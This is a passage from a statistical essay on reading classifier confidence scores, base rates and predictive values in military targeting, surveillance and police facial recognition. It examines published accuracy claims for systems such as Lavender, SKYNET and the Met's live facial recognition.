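The objection is right that the score includes a base rate, but that base rate comes from the calibration data. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classification rule, computed from the true probabilities, needs a correction when the mix of classes changes. More training or temperature scaling on the old data would not remove that need. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic classifier in use when an outbreak begins. A patient with the same symptoms is now more likely to have the disease, so the classifier's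 output for those symptoms should change.

If engineers calibrated the score at one target per 1,000 contacts, the objection holds, and 0.95 means a 95% chance that the contact is a target. Applying the correction would then wrongly reduce that probability to 2%. So the operator, or whoever sets up the display, has to know the mix of contacts used for calibration.

When nobody knows whether the scores are calibrated for a region, adding them up over a set of contacts gives a rough check, because calibrated probabilities sum to the expected number of targets. In the launcher example, 116 vehicles had scores of at least 0.9, so calibrated scores would imply at least 104 expected launchers. If intelligence officers believe that the region holds about 20, either they are badly wrong or the scores are not calibrated for that region. A system calibrated for it would rarely show 0.95, since that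 would take evidence about 19,000 times as probable from a launcher as from another vehicle, and the launcher alarm was only 160 times as probable.

The ECE is a poor check here, even when measured in the field, because the 116 alarms make up only 0.6% of the vehicles. If the alarms had an average score of 0.99 but only 14% of them were launchers, and every other vehicle's score were perfectly calibrated, the ECE would be about 0.005. That is lower than the ECE of any network in the radar test, even though most of the system's alarms would be false.

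### When contacts no longer look as they did in testing

The correction, like the earlier conversion of test results to the field, assumes that only the mix of classes has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this a prior probability shift. Each class must still look as it did in the test, which is hard to guarantee for the "other vehicles" because they include whatever happens to be on the road.

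A softmax classifier must divide a total score of 1 among the classes it knows, even when an object belongs to none of them. *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits that confidently labels a picture of a cat as a digit. Adding an "other" class helps only with objects similar to those developers put in it.

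Unfamiliar objects do not reliably get low scores. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested this on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They trained classifiers on two of the three types, then showed them all three and measured how well a low softmax score picked out the type left out of training. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar ship gets a lower score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. They tested six pretrained networks on two datasets, leaving out each ship type in turn, which made six cases per network. The best network in each case had an AUROC between 42% and 75%, and in three of the six cases it was below 50%, meaning that the unfamiliar ships tended to get higher scores than the familiar ones.

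Awais and colleagues also tried measuring how far an image's features lay from the average for each known class. This raised the figure to 88% for tankers in one dataset but gave 48% for tankers in the other, so a designer can't count on this method either.

A new sensor changes how every target looks. The two ship datasets come from different satellites, one with a resolution of about 20 metres and the other about 1.5 metres. When Awais and colleagues trained on the coarser images and tested on the finer ones, one network classified 64.5% of the ships correctly. It labelled 99.8% of the cargo ships correctly but none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Cargo ships made up 64.5% of the test set, so labelling every ship "cargo" would have been just as accurate. Correcting for the new mix of ships could not fix this, because the score hardly distinguished the types any more.

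Even with the same sensor, the same target can get different scores. Zhang and Su cut people out of low-contrast infrared images and pasted them into higher-contrast ones, leaving the pixels of the people themselves unchanged. The average score rose by 0.15, compared with pasting them into another low-contrast image. Moving people the other way lowered it by 0.11. The samples were small (44 people in one direction and 36 in the other). A classifier tested over farmland in winter may therefore give different scores to the same people on warm tarmac.

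Decoys are designed to break the assumption, and they limit the probability in the same way the crane lorries did. If the software cannot tell 40 decoys from the 20 real launchers, no contact can be more than one-third likely to be a launcher. The formula would still turn a score of 0.9999 into 91%, because the test behind that score included no decoys.

In all these cases the formula gives an answer without any sign that its assumption has failed. It is still better than reading 0.95 as 95%, which ignores the base rate and doesn't account for unfamiliar objects either. But if non-targets in new surroundings are more likely to get high scores than they were in the test, the corrected number is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. If camouflage or a new sensor gives real targets low scores, the correction can instead understate the chance that a low-scoring contact is a target.

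### From the class to hostility

Even a perfect correction yields only the probability that the label is right, and a label such as "armed man" or "truck", like "T-72" earlier, leaves allegiance open. To get the probability that a contact is hostile, the operator also needs to know what share of correctly labelled contacts are hostile:

P(hostile) = P(label correct) × P(hostile | label correct) + P(label wrong) × P(hostile | label wrong)

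Suppose a system labels 100 people "armed man" in a district where that label is right 95% of the time. Of the 95 who are armed, 38 are enemy fighters, and the other 57 are policemen, allied militia and herders guarding their animals. The five unarmed people are civilians. A person picked at random from the 100 has a 38% chance of being an enemy fighter, although the display could correctly show 0.95 for each of them.

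Better image recognition would barely change this. If the label were always right and the same 40% of armed men were enemy fighters, the figure would rise from 38% to 40%. To identify enemy fighters more reliably, the operator needs evidence about allegiance, such as the positions of friendly units, intercepted radio traffic or what the men have been doing for the past hour. Even an enemy fighter is not always a lawful target, because the law of armed conflict protects those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

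US Army researchers Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) treat threat assessment as a separate step. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, they write that future systems could combine several sources of data to estimate whether a person is a threat, and show how uncertain that estimate is. They also say that current target classifiers perform poorly in complex surroundings missing from the training data. In their virtual-reality simulation, a display above each approaching soldier showed an estimate on a scale from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy".

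A threat estimate of this kind would need the same checks as any other score. If developers calibrated it in a setting where half of the approaching soldiers were enemies, a reading of 95% would overstate the danger on a street where nearly everyone was friendly. The scale in the simulation also leaves out people who are neither friend nor enemy, such as the herders in the district described above.

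## Which base rate applies to a contact

The examples so far have included the prevalence: one vehicle in 1,000 was a launcher, and about one cargo item in 100 held a threat. An operator in the field is not given that number. A contact also belongs to many populations at once, and the share of targets differs among them.

### One vehicle in four populations

Suppose the launcher software raises an alarm late one evening for a vehicle parked at a timber yard in the north of the region. Intelligence officers have just picked up a nearby radio transmission that sounds like a launcher crew. The alarm multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by 160, as before, but the starting odds depend on which other vehicles the operator compares it with. The counts are fictional.

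| Population | Launchers | Probability before the alarm | Probability after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle scanned in the region | 20 of 20,000 | 0.1% | 14% |
| Vehicles in the northern sector tonight | 4 of 400 | 1% | 62% |
| Vehicles within 2 km of the transmission | 2 of 10 | 20% | 98% |
| Vehicles parked at timber yards | 1 of 2,000 | 0.05% | 7% |

Each of the four results is correct for its group, but the vehicle belongs to all four groups, and Bayes' rule does not determine which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

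The choice of reference class can make two careful people disagree. *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996) suggests that experimental subjects who seem to misuse a base rate may often have a different reference class in mind from the experimenter's. Similarly, a drone pilot who says 14% and an intelligence officer who says 98% may both have calculated correctly.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule favours the group near the transmission over the whole region, if ten vehicles are enough for reliable statistics. It doesn't help with the timber yards, which only partly overlap the other groups. The class that fits every description (at a timber yard, in the north, near the transmission) may contain only this vehicle, which would leave no statistics to use.

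Treating the probability as a degree of belief about this one vehicle, rather than a frequency in some group, does not avoid the choice of reference class. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) credits Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, with showing how widely the problem applies, and argues that the real difficulty is knowing which objective facts should constrain the belief. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem for systems that make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An engineer with data on thousands of past contacts could use such tools to find groupings that predict well on average, but the operator would still have to decide about the vehicle at the timber yard.

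### Narrowing the population

Moving from the region's base rate to the northern sector's applies Bayes' rule. The sector holds 4 of the 20 launchers (20%) but only 396 of the 19,980 other vehicles (2%), so a launcher is about ten times as likely as another vehicle to be there. Multiplying the region's odds of 1 to 999 by ten gives about 1 to 99, which are the sector's prior odds. An analyst can treat the location as part of the base rate or as evidence about the vehicle and get the same answer.

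*Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) argues that real settings may not separate base rates from evidence about the individual case as cleanly as psychologists' experiments do. The formula works without that separation as long as each fact is counted only once. An analyst who started from the sector's 1% and then multiplied the odds by ten because the sector was suspicious would be counting the sector twice, and would get 94% instead of 62%.

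The alarm must also be as informative in the narrow group as in the wide one. The northern sector may be full of timber lorries with cranes, which could trigger more false alarms. If the false alarm probability there were 3% instead of 0.5%, the software would flag about 12 of the 396 other vehicles along with about three launchers, and the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher would fall from 62% to 21%. Prevalence, hit rate and false alarm probability should all describe the same population, so there is little point in narrowing the group further than the test data allow.

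### "This vehicle is not a random draw"

An experienced operator may object that a base rate doesn't apply to this vehicle because it wasn't picked at random. Somebody drove it to the yard for a reason that had nothing to do with the thousands of buses and tractors elsewhere in the region. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended a similar view in 1977 and 1981. Koehler and Shaviro (1990), in *Veridical Verdicts*, an article on statistical evidence in court, list him among those who think a base rate is irrelevant unless it has a causal link to the case.

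Koehler and Shaviro disagree. They define a base rate as the probability for a randomly selected member of a group before any case-specific information. Such information then changes that probability, so the base rate is still needed as a starting point. They borrow an example from the law professor Charles Nesson, in which 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard while the other one hides in a shed. Before any evidence about individuals, the odds that a given prisoner took part are 24 to 1. Suppose further evidence leaves a juror 75% sure that one of them took part, which is odds of 3 to 1. That evidence must have been eight times as probable if he was the man in the shed as if he took part. If the juror had ignored the base rate and started from even odds, the same evidence would have left only an 11% chance of guilt.

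An operator who relies on the alarm alone also needs starting odds. If those odds are even, as in the half-and-half test, the probability that the contact is a target after an alarm is 99.4%.

The operator is right that the vehicle is not a random draw from all 20,000, because the drone flew to the timber yard in response to the transmission. But this is a reason to use the group near the transmission, which also has a base rate.

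In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) makes a more cautious case against applying Bayes' rule mechanically when nobody has checked its assumptions or asked what the decision-maker wants to achieve. He calls real-world base rates ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, and adds that people can sometimes ignore them without harm, for example when the available information is redundant. These are good reasons to treat the 14% as rough, but they don't justify believing a 0.95 on the screen, because that number has a base rate built in too.

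### How cueing raises the prevalence

A designer can get better alarms by screening a narrower population. In the 2015 version of the cargo example, Cazares adds a second, more expensive scanner that examines only the 590 items flagged by the first.

| | Items examined | Threats among them | Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 10,100 | 100 | 1% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
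| Second scanner | 590 | 90 | 15% | 88 | 25 | 78% |

The 2017 version has 20 false alarms at the second scanner instead of 25, which makes the final predictive value 81%.

Cazares notes that the improvement may come from the more complex machine or from the higher prevalence. In the 2015 numbers, it comes almost entirely from prevalence. The second scanner has the same 5% false alarm probability as the first and a slightly better hit rate, 98% instead of 90%. If it had screened all 10,100 items alone at those rates, only about 16% of its alarms would have been correct.

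The cargo starts at odds of 1 to 100. The first alarm multiplies these odds by 18 and the second by almost 20, which gives about 3.5 to 1. Neither scanner can overcome the low base rate on its own, but two moderate pieces of evidence can do so together.

The drawback is that more threats get through. The ten that the first scanner misses never reach the second, which misses two more, so 12 of the 100 threats get onto the aircraft. Cazares leaves programme managers to decide whether that is acceptable. She also notes that a manager might drop the first scanner if the second performs well enough alone, but the expensive machine would then have to process all 10,100 items.

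### When both stages make the same mistake

The rise to 78% depends on the second scanner clearing most of the items that the first wrongly flagged. Koehler and Shaviro explain the underlying probability rule, which is that the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Two independent coin tosses both come up heads a quarter of the time, but if one coin always matched the other, both would come up heads half the time.

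If the two scanners' errors are independent, 5% of 5% of harmless items set off both, or 25 out of 10,000. If both scanners always err on the same items, the figure is 5%, or 500. Suppose some of the first scanner's 500 false alarms come from blocks of modelling clay as dense as explosive, and the second scanner also measures density. The second scanner then flags every block of clay and 5% of the other harmless items.

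| Blocks of clay among the 500 false alarms | False alarms left after the second scanner | Final predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 78% |
| 100 | 120 | 42% |
| 200 | 215 | 29% |
| 500 | 500 | 15% |

In the last row, the second scanner's only effect is that two more threats are missed. A chemical test might do much better, even if its overall error rates were worse, because clay and explosive differ chemically. Similarly, a soldier who confirms a launcher alarm by looking at the frame that triggered it adds less than a second sensor would, because the soldier and the software may both mistake a crane lorry for a launcher.

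Intelligence can also overlap with an alarm. If the officers linked the transmission to a launcher crew partly because the software had flagged a vehicle there the day before, the 20% in the first table already includes some of the software's evidence. Multiplying it by 160 would then count that evidence twice.

A human second stage complicates this further, because people's error rates depend on what they expect to find. Silk (1995), in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, analysed US Army tests in which people searched infrared or simulated infrared images for military vehicles. Observers raised about 20 times as many false alarms in one set of tests, where nearly every image contained three to seven targets, as in another test, where most images contained exactly one. The comparison isn't clean, since the first set used photographs of a scale model and the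 other test used real infrared images, but Silk attributes the difference mainly to expectation.

Silk had better-controlled evidence from within the one-target test. The testers took ten backgrounds and altered only the target's pixels, to make it look less like a military vehicle. When observers missed the target more often, they also raised more false alarms, although the backgrounds were identical. Silk argues that they had learned to expect one target per image, so those who had not found it picked something else.

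An operator who knows that a contact has already passed one stage may accept it more readily. This can be sensible when targets are more common among such contacts. But if testers measured the operator's false alarm probability on uncued images, that figure may be too low for cued ones, which would make the calculated predictive value too high.

### Searching open country

In open country, as on the convoy's road, nobody can count the non-targets. Silk had this problem when he tried to turn his human observers' false alarms per image into a probability. He needed to know how many objects each observer had correctly dismissed, and he writes that in a realistic search it isn't even clear what that number means. He instead added an unknown "false alarm opportunity rate" to his model, but he could not separate it from the observers' ability to tell targets from background.

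The positive predictive value needs only the expected numbers of true and false alarms, and an analyst can express both per unit of area:

positive predictive value = (target density × hit rate) / (target density × hit rate + false alarm density)

Suppose there are 2 targets in 1,000 square kilometres, the hit rate is 80%, and the software raises 0.05 false alarms per square kilometre. The density of true alarms is 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016 per square kilometre, and the predictive value is 0.0016 / 0.0516, or about 3%. Over the whole area, the operator can expect 1.6 true alarms and 50 false ones.

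To reach a predictive value of 90%, the false alarm density would have to fall to about 0.00018 per square kilometre, or one false alarm per 5,600 square kilometres.

The base rate for a contact depends on which area is used to calculate it, which is another case of the reference class problem. If intelligence places both targets within a particular 100 square kilometres, the software raises only about five false alarms there, and the predictive value rises to 24%. False alarm density can also vary within the search area. Suppose 900 square kilometres are farmland with 9 false alarms and the other 100 are towns and scrapyards with 41. If each part contains one target, an alarm has about an 8% chance of being right over the farmland and about a 2% chance over the towns and scrapyards, so the overall figure of 3% isn't accurate for either part.

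### Estimating the prevalence

Cazares suggests using historical data or intelligence tips to estimate roughly whether the prevalence is likely to be very low. Even a rough range can be informative. If intelligence officers believe the region contains between 10 and 40 launchers, the chance that an alarm is right is between about 7% and 24%.

Another method uses the alarms themselves. The share of contacts that raise an alarm is made up of true and false alarms:

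alarm share = prevalence × Pd + (1 − prevalence) × Pfa

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (alarm share − Pfa) / (Pd − Pfa)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the launcher example, 116 of 20,000 vehicles trigger an alarm, or 0.58%. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm probability of exactly 0.5%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.1%, or 20 launchers, which is correct.

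But nobody knows the false alarm probability that precisely. If testers can only narrow it to between 0.4% and 0.6%, the estimated prevalence ranges from about 0.2% to slightly below zero. At 0.4%, the software would raise about 80 false alarms, and the remaining 36 alarms would imply 45 launchers. At 0.6%, it would raise 120 false alarms, which is more than the total number of alarms it actually raised. So anywhere from zero to 31% of the alarms could be real.

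Chance adds to the uncertainty. Even if the false alarm probability is exactly 0.5%, the number of false alarms could easily be 20 above or below the expected 100, which shifts the estimate by about 25 launchers. The method works much better when targets are common, but operators most need the answer when targets are rare. In the region with 2,000 launchers, the same doubt about the false alarm probability moves the estimate only between 9.9% and 10.1%.

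If analysts can identify flagged vehicles afterwards, they can estimate the predictive value directly from a random sample of alarms, without knowing the prevalence. If they checked 30 alarms and found 4 launchers, the estimate would be 13%, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 30%. That range is still wide, but the estimate doesn't depend on a false alarm probability measured somewhere else.

### Checking only what the system flagged

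Records of past cases include only those that somebody checked. In Cazares's examples, staff load cargo that raises no alarm straight onto the aircraft, and a convoy drives over any stretch of road where the bomb detector detected nothing. If analysts identify all 116 flagged vehicles in the launcher example and nobody looks at the other 19,884, the records will contain 16 launchers, all of which raised an alarm. The hit rate will then appear to be 100% when it is actually 80%.

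The records also give two misleading figures for prevalence. Dividing the 16 known launchers by all 20,000 vehicles gives 0.08%, which is slightly too low. Dividing them by the 116 vehicles that somebody examined gives 14%, which is far too high. The 14% is a correct predictive value, but an analyst who entered it into Bayes' rule as the prevalence would count the alarm twice and conclude that the next alarm had a 96% chance of being a launcher.

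To find the missed launchers, analysts would have to check a random sample of the vehicles that raised no alarm. This takes a lot of work when targets are rare. With 4 launchers among 19,884 vehicles, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, and finding none would still be compatible with as many as 60 missed launchers.

Often nobody finds out what a flagged vehicle was. Suppose analysts identify 40 of the 116 alarms, 6 as launchers and 34 as other vehicles, while the remaining 76 drive away or burn beyond recognition. Launchers could make up anywhere from 5% to 71% of the alarms. A unit that records every unidentified vehicle as a launcher will report 71%, and planners may then treat that figure as the historical rate. The 15% among the identified vehicles is a better guess only if those vehicles resemble the unidentified ones, which is doubtful if analysts started with the clearest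 pictures.

### When the mix changes

Cazares warns that estimates of prevalence can vary with time and place. A successful campaign also lowers prevalence. If the operators find and destroy 16 of the 20 launchers, the next scan will detect about three of the remaining four and still raise about 100 false alarms. The predictive value falls from 14% to 3%, unless the operators have kept track of the vehicles they already ruled out.

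An enemy can deliberately change the base rate. If launcher crews learn that their radio transmissions attract drones, they can place transmitters beside ordinary traffic. Suppose this lowers the proportion of launchers among vehicles near suspicious transmissions from 2 in 10 to 2 in 100. An alarm there then has a 77% chance of being right, but an operator using last month's figures would put it at 98%. If the launchers stop transmitting and only the false transmitters remain, every alarm in that group is false. The enemy has the most reason to imitate or avoid cues that have worked well, so old records are least reliable for the cues operators trust most.

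Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. For the whole region, every value in the 7% to 24% range justifies a second look, and none reaches the 90% that the earlier example required for a strike, so more precise intelligence about the number of launchers would not change what the operator should do. It might change the decision near the transmission. If the prevalence there could be anything from 5% to 30%, the probability after an alarm could be anything from 89% to 99%, which includes values below and above the 90% threshold.

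Koehler and Shaviro compare two juries that both put a plaintiff's case at 60%, one after hearing extensive evidence and the other after hearing very little. They argue that if accurate verdicts are the only aim, the amount of evidence should make no difference. A jury has to decide on the evidence it has heard, but a commander can often wait for the drone to make another pass. Waiting is usually worthwhile if one more picture could easily move the estimate from 95% to 20%.

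## What published accuracy figures for real systems tell us

The launcher example used an invented hit rate, false alarm probability and prevalence. For a real system, the public usually gets a single percentage, which is hard to use without knowing which conditional probability it is, which population it describes and how it was checked.

### The Air Force detector that was "90% confident"

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that was looking for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanted angle. It then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy at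 "maybe about 25 percent", and said "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

Neither number has a clear definition. The 25% could be a predictive value, a hit rate or the share of all images the program labelled correctly. The 90% is probably an average confidence score, but it could also mean that the program reported high confidence in nine cases out of ten. Simpson's spoken account is the only source for either figure, and the article gives no count of images, missiles or other objects.

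Rarity alone could produce such a gap. Suppose the 25% is a predictive value and a score of 0.9 was calibrated on a test in which half the contacts were missiles. For the odds to drop from 9:1 to 1:3, the prior odds would have to fall by a factor of 27, so that about one contact in 28 was a missile.

Simpson's account suggests that the change of view was responsible instead, since he blamed the wrong training data and described nothing to suggest that missiles were scarcer in the second set. A missile seen from the side may show a nose, fins and a launcher underneath, while from above it may be only a long, narrow shape, much like a pipe on a trailer. If the program could no longer tell the two apart, it would be as likely to raise an alarm for a trailer as for a missile. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the predictive value would equal the prevalence. If one contact in four was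 a missile, 25% of the program's alarms would be correct, so missiles need not have been rare to produce that figure.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If only the mix of contacts had changed, an engineer could correct the scores with Bayes' rule. If the overhead view caused the problem, the program would need training on overhead images, and according to the article, armed forces often have plenty of data of one type and very little of others. Testers could tell which explanation was right by measuring the hit rate and false alarm probability separately for each sensor, because rarer targets would not change either one.

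Later accounts have made the figures sound firmer than they are. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the 90% a "confidence interval", a statistical term for a range around an estimate. A 2026 article in Air Force Times attributes the 25% to "real conditions", although Simpson was describing an experiment.

### Lavender's "90 percent accuracy"

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. His unnamed sources said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and judged the system 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. They said the army approved its sweeping use about two weeks into the war.

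The system had already flagged everyone in that sample, so the 90% is an estimate of predictive value and already includes the base rate. Someone who knew only that the system was "90% accurate" might mistake this for a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm probability of 10%. If 2% of the population were affiliated with Hamas, applying Bayes' rule to those rates would give a predictive value of 16%, which would be wrong because it counts the base rate twice.

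Taken at face value, the figure means that about 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked had no such affiliation. Sampling error makes little difference. If the staff checked 300 people, the figure's 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 93%.

The hit rate can't be calculated from the sample, because nobody checked the people Lavender had not marked. As an invented example, suppose it marked 30,000 people, 27,000 of them correctly, in a population that also included 2 million unaffiliated people. The hit rate would be 90% if there were 30,000 affiliated people in all, but 50% if there were 54,000. The false alarm probability would be 0.15% in both cases, so an official could truthfully claim that the system had left 99.85% of unaffiliated people unmarked, even though it had marked 3,000 of them.

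How the staff decided who was affiliated matters more than the sample size. If they relied on the same phone records or informants as the system, they would have confirmed some of its mistakes. Affiliation with Hamas also does not make someone a fighter. Abraham reports that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, and if the staff counted those identifications as correct, the share of fighters was below 90%. The 90% figure describes the list when they drew the sample. If officers later lowered the threshold to get more names, the predictive value probably fell.

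In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If they do, the error rate among the people attacked could be well below 10%. One of Abraham's sources instead described spending about 20 seconds per target to check that the person was male. That check would remove any women marked by mistake, but none of the wrongly marked men.

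Outsiders cannot settle which account is right. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The published figures for SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) project, are false alarm probabilities, and the reader has to supply the base rate. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of leaked NSA slides dated June 2012. NSA analysts were looking for couriers who served al-Qaeda's leaders. They had records for about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had been active in Pakistan, and they searched for phones whose use and travel resembled those of known couriers.

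The analysts had seven known courier phones. They held out each one in turn, trained a classifier on the other six and on a random selection of Pakistani phones, and tried to find the one they had held out. They assumed the random phones did not belong to couriers. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the classifier flagged 0.18% of the other phones. When the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

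Applied to 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18% gives 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% gives 4,400. The press has sometimes mixed these up, as when SiliconANGLE (2016) pairs the 0.008% rate with 99,000 people, which is the earlier classifier's count. The slides don't give the total number of couriers, so the positive predictive value depends on the number one assumes.

| Couriers assumed among the 55 million | Couriers flagged | Predictive value at 0.18% | Predictive value at 0.008% |
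|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

Even with the better classifier, most of the flagged phones would be false alarms unless Pakistan had almost 9,000 al-Qaeda couriers.

The figure of 4,400 false alarms is a rough estimate. The analysts tested about 100,000 random phones, and 0.008% of those is eight phones. Given sampling error alone, a count of eight is consistent with a true rate that would produce between about 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms nationwide. The threshold is even less certain, because a rule that catches half of seven couriers depends on three or four phones.

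Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights cases, raised a different objection. ZME Science quotes him as calling the assessment worthless if the agency had tested the model on the same records it used for training. According to the slides, the analysts held out each courier, so the objection doesn't apply to the couriers. The slides don't make clear whether the random phones in the test were also held out. If they weren't, the real false alarm probability was probably higher.

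The analysts also ran a check on all 55 million phones. Of the 100 highest-scoring phones, six were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had them under surveillance, and so were 21 of the top 500. A random selection of 100 phones would have included 0.13 tasked phones on average. The slides therefore give a prevalence of 0.13% and something like a predictive value of 6%, but both figures are for phones that the agency was already watching. Some of the tasked phones may not have belonged to couriers, and some of the other 94 may have. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist. A reporter who travels to meet militants may leave much the same phone records as a courier, so journalists may be a source of false alarms in this search.

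Accounts differ on what the agency did with the output. Ars Technica argued in 2016, under the headline *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, that the errors could have been deadly. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* is more cautious, because nobody outside the agency knows whether it later refined the method or dropped it. The slides present the results as preliminary and highlight phones the agency was not yet watching that had interesting travel patterns. That fits a search for surveillance leads, where a predictive value of 1% might be acceptable. Concluding that thousands of false alarms led to thousands of deaths would require evidence that the agency passed flagged phones to people who ordered strikes without much further checking, and the slides contain none.

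### Facial recognition in London

Police forces in London publish a nearly complete count of alerts from live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. An officer reviews each alert before anyone acts on it. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, published an annual report in October 2025 covering September 2024 to September 2025. It was still the latest in November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

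BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the Met scanned more than 3 million faces that year and counted ten false alerts. The Met gives its false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is ten divided by the number of faces scanned. Almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist, so this rate is very close to the false alarm probability.

An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest began with a separate correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts including the 10 false ones, so at most about 1% were false. South West Londoner, a local news site, gives 0.56% for 2025, based on deployment records. The false alert rate per alert is well over a thousand times the rate per face,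 though both are low.

Two other deployments look quite different.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | at least 972 | 10 | 0.0003% | at most 1% |
| Railway stations, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

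The first row comes from The Verge's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. Its subheading gives the figure as 86%, although seven out of eight is 87.5%. A supporter of the technology could have counted the errors against all 8,600 faces scanned and described the same afternoon as 99.9% free of error.

Targets were rare in the Met's recent record, but its alerts were still reliable, unlike those of the launcher software. About one face in 3,100 led to an arrest, while only about one in 300,000 caused a false alert. Correct alerts were therefore roughly a hundred times as common as false ones, which gives a predictive value of about 99%. Targets were more common for the launcher software, at one in 1,000, but its false alarm probability was one in 200.

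The Met's threshold also shows how little can be learned from a raw score alone. The force usually sets it at 0.64, and never below 0.6, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. No more than 1% of all alerts are false, but if 0.64 were the probability of a correct match, about a third of the weakest alerts would be. Here the score is probably too low to be read as a probability.

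The British Transport Police's railway trial had the lowest rate of false alerts per face but the highest possible rate per alert. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports 18 deployments, a single alert, and no arrests from it. At the Met's rates, 500,000 faces would have produced one or two false alerts and about 160 arrests. The single false alert is therefore in line with the Met's record, but the lack of correct alerts is not. Perhaps almost nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras, or the system failed to recognise those who did. The published counts can't show which, because a wanted person who walks by without an alert leaves no record.

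Each side in the British debate chooses the denominator that suits it. Sir Mark Rowley, commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, compares 12 false alerts "last year" with more than three million faces. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* instead uses a rate per unit of time for a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. That rate depends on how busy the street is and how many wanted people live nearby, and it leaves out false alerts.

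The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) also cites the 3 million faces, but as the number of people subjected to surveillance. It adds that most of those flagged were not wanted for arrest. That claim uses the same denominator as the predictive value, but a narrower definition of a target. Watchlists can include people whom officers want to check on without arresting them, so an alert can match the right face and still count as a failure by the group's measure. For the railway trial, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (Big Brother Watch, 2026) counts alerts.

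Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people, an imbalance that the force says is not statistically significant given so few cases. Whether that is right depends on what share of the faces scanned belonged to black people, which neither side in the dispute over race has given. If the share was half, and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve black people by chance about 5% of the time. If it was a fifth, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The make-up of the watchlist could matter too, since a false alert requires a resemblance to somebody on it.

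None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest, but a mistaken stop can still harm the person stopped. The system had wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson on an earlier occasion. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents. In a statement to Big Brother Watch, quoted by South West Londoner, he said he was bringing a legal challenge. The Met later won the case.

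### Claims about Maven

No comparable counts are public for Maven, the US military's main targeting software. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials credit it with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war. That is roughly one target every three minutes, but the rate doesn't show how many were misidentified. If 99% of 2,000 targets were correctly identified, about 20 were not. At 90%, about 200 were not. Either percentage would measure the accuracy of the whole process, including human review, and the software's own alarms could have been much less reliable than the final list.

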